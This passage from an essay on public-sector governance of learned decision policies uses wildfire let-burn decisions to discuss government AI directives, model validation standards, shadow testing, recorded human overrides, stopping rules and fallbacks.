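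Canadian departments must also check data for unintended bias before launch and monitor results afterwards. In the 2023 version of the directive, a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4, and level 4 systems need the Treasury Board's approval. Canada mainly sets lighter duties at lower levels rather than granting case-by-case waivers. The directive covers only systems in production, so it may not apply while an agency is testing a policy without acting on it.

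### What the rules leave out

None of the three governments sets a minimum for overlap, requires an effective sample size or specifies how an agency should validate a simulator. An agency could meet a general duty to test by using an off-policy estimate that depends on two patients, or a simulation that nobody has compared with real fires.

The EU AI Act's data rules fit learned policies poorly. They set quality standards for training, validation and testing data "whenever such data sets are used". A policy that learns in a simulator generates its own training data, and the quality of that data depends on the simulator's assumptions about wind, regrowth and crews. The Act does not explain how its standards apply to those assumptions.

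The rules address a policy's objective only indirectly. OMB tells agencies to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes" in their impact assessments. The EU requires providers to document what a system is designed to optimise. A fire agency could satisfy both by stating that its policy minimises acres burned. It would not have to show how the policy performs on smoke, houses lost or future fuel, or explain who chose the measure.

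### Evidence in proportion to risk

Standards for models give more practical help. The UK Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on government analysis, in 2015, following a review of departments' models. The government had ordered the review after modelling errors led it to cancel a rail franchise competition in 2012. The guidance separates the roles of commissioning an analysis, carrying it out and checking it. Simple, low-risk work may need only basic checks, while complex work behind a major decision may need external review. The guidance covers analysis of any kind, so a British department can apply it to an off-policy estimate as well as to a simulator.

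In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. Analysts first define the question and the model's exact role in answering it. They then judge how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. These two judgments determine the *model risk*, which sets how demanding the tests should be.

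NASA issued NASA-STD-7009 in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a model called Crater to assess damage from a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model. The standard takes into account a model's influence and the consequences of error, and rates eight aspects of credibility from 0 to 4. For validation, a model can score 4 only by agreeing with real-world data, and agreement with another simulation earns at most a 2. McGregor and colleagues made the second kind of check when they compared their surrogate with the full Deschutes simulator.

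All three standards require stronger evidence when officials rely more on a model and when a mistake would do more harm. A rough model may be good enough for stationing a spare helicopter on a quiet day, because a dispatcher can easily move it. The same model would need much more testing before an agency used it to decide whether to leave a town without air support.

These standards mostly concern models for assessing options already identified. A policy search tends to select options whose benefits the model overestimates, so analysts also need to test the model in the conditions that the selected policy would create, such as those in a forest where managers have let several fires burn.

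### Applying the standards to a let-burn policy

Suppose a learned policy recommends which lightning fires to let burn in a remote forest. Following V&V 40, the agency starts with a precise question: should the manager let this fire burn today? It then defines the conditions of use. The policy will advise only in mild weather and only on fires at least ten miles from any town, and the manager will also see a fire analyst's assessment.

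The next factor is the policy's influence, which depends on what other evidence the manager has. The analyst provides a separate check on tomorrow's fire spread, so the manager depends on the policy only in part. But the simulator may be the only evidence for the benefit of having less fuel in twenty years, so the policy's influence there is high even though a human makes the decision.

The agency then considers the harm from a mistake. In simulations by Houtman and colleagues, letting a fire burn saved an average of $2.47 million in later firefighting. If an escaped fire cost $141 million, as Dragon Bravo did to suppress, and nothing else mattered, letting fires burn would pay only if fewer than about 1.75% escaped (2.47/141). With an escape rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no escapes in $n$ independent fires is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.75%, the agency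 would need $n$ large enough that

$$(1-0.0175)^n \le 0.05$$

or about 170 let-burn fires in a row without an escape. A single escape would raise the total needed to about 270. If an escape in the chosen valley would cost only $14 million, the break-even rate would be about 18%, and 16 fires without an escape would be enough.

This calculation leaves out timber, smoke, houses and the ecological benefits of fire, so an agency should not use these thresholds as they stand. But it shows how much the required evidence depends on the harm. An agency with 20 let-burn fires a year could collect the smaller sample in one season but would need more than eight years to collect the larger one.

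Finally, the agency compares the evidence it has with what it needs. The Deschutes simulator does not cover droughts worse than any in its weather records, much as Crater did not cover the foam, and researchers have barely checked the simulator's estimates of regrowth and suppression against real fires. The evidence would support running the policy alongside managers without acting on its advice, but not letting it make decisions.

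### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the policy makes recommendations on live cases but nobody acts on them. This can reveal practical failures that a desk evaluation misses, such as weather data arriving too late or fires unlike any in the training data. It also shows how often the policy and the staff disagree.

Suppose the policy and the managers agree on 170 of a season's 200 fires. The policy would have let 24 of the others burn, but the managers suppressed them. All 24 stayed small, but nobody knows what they would have done if left alone, so their size doesn't show that the managers were right. Analysts can test the policy better on the 170 agreed cases, by comparing its predicted outcomes with the real ones, but those are probably the easier cases.

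The disagreements are still useful if managers record their reasons before they see the policy's recommendation. If several managers mention a wet meadow that the database omits, the agency has found a hidden confounder and can start recording it. Independent experts can also review the 24 cases without knowing which choice came from the policy, although their judgement cannot replace the missing outcomes.

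American agencies need to protect the records of a shadow test. Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI output is a federal record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it in a decision. Since nobody relies on a shadow recommendation, staff might conclude that they can delete it. Before the test starts, the agency should decide to keep every recommendation and the data the policy used.

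### Advice and recorded overrides

The next step is to show officials the recommendations, let them override the policy and record their reasons. This tests the policy and its users together, and the policy may perform very differently alone. Suppose the policy recommends letting 100 fires burn. Managers follow 80 of the recommendations and override 20, and none of the 80 fires escapes. The managers may have overridden the 20 most dangerous recommendations, so the agency could not expect the same result if it stopped checking.

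Officials do not always check a computer's output closely. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks changed the category a computer had assigned to an unemployed person in only 0.58% of cases. A low override rate does not prove over-reliance, since the advice may be good. But in the Swiss refugee trial, officers followed 97% of recommendations even though the software had picked many of the cantons at random, so their acceptance was little evidence that a recommendation was good.

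Other officials largely ignore the advice, which limits how much even an accurate policy can improve results. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines Kentucky after the state required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. Judges' bail decisions changed significantly, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to old habits. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a Wisconsin trial in which a judge received risk scores in randomly chosen cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

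The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a fault made a computer display wrong risk scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff, who had other information about the families, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Fire managers might similarly notice a wrong wind speed, but they would be much less likely to notice a wrong estimate of fuel decades from now.

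OPM's argument depends on staff reviewing recommendations independently. An agency can get direct evidence of whether its own staff do this by giving them some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many they catch. The test would have to be in a training simulator, because giving staff bad advice about a real fire would be indefensible.

### Limited areas, stopping rules and a fallback

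An agency can see what the new actions achieve only when staff act on the recommendations. It can begin where mistakes would do the least harm, such as with remote fires in mild weather, but good results there would not justify using the policy near towns or in a drought. The agency should avoid retraining the policy during this stage, because results from the old version may not apply to the new one. OMB requires agencies to reassess a system after significant modifications.

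The agency needs to set a *stopping rule* before the first fire. Suppose it considers a 1% escape rate acceptable and plans to stop after a second escape among 40 let-burn fires. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 6% chance of stopping a sound policy. The chance of stopping rises to about a third if the true rate is 3%, and to about 92% if it is 10%. The rule would therefore probably catch a very bad policy but could easily miss a moderately bad one. The agency should also stop the trial at once if a fire seriously threatens a town, however many fires have escaped.

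The agency also needs a *fallback*, a way to continue safely without the policy. OMB asks for a fail-safe where practicable, and Canada's directive covers continuity planning. For phone calls, staff can return to a rota the same day. Let-burn fires are harder because they keep burning after the policy is switched off, and crews may have missed the best time to put them out. The agency would have to keep crews in reserve for each of these fires and limit how many burn at once. Under the current presumption of full suppression, American federal agencies could still run a let-burn policy in shadow, recording its recommendations without acting on them.
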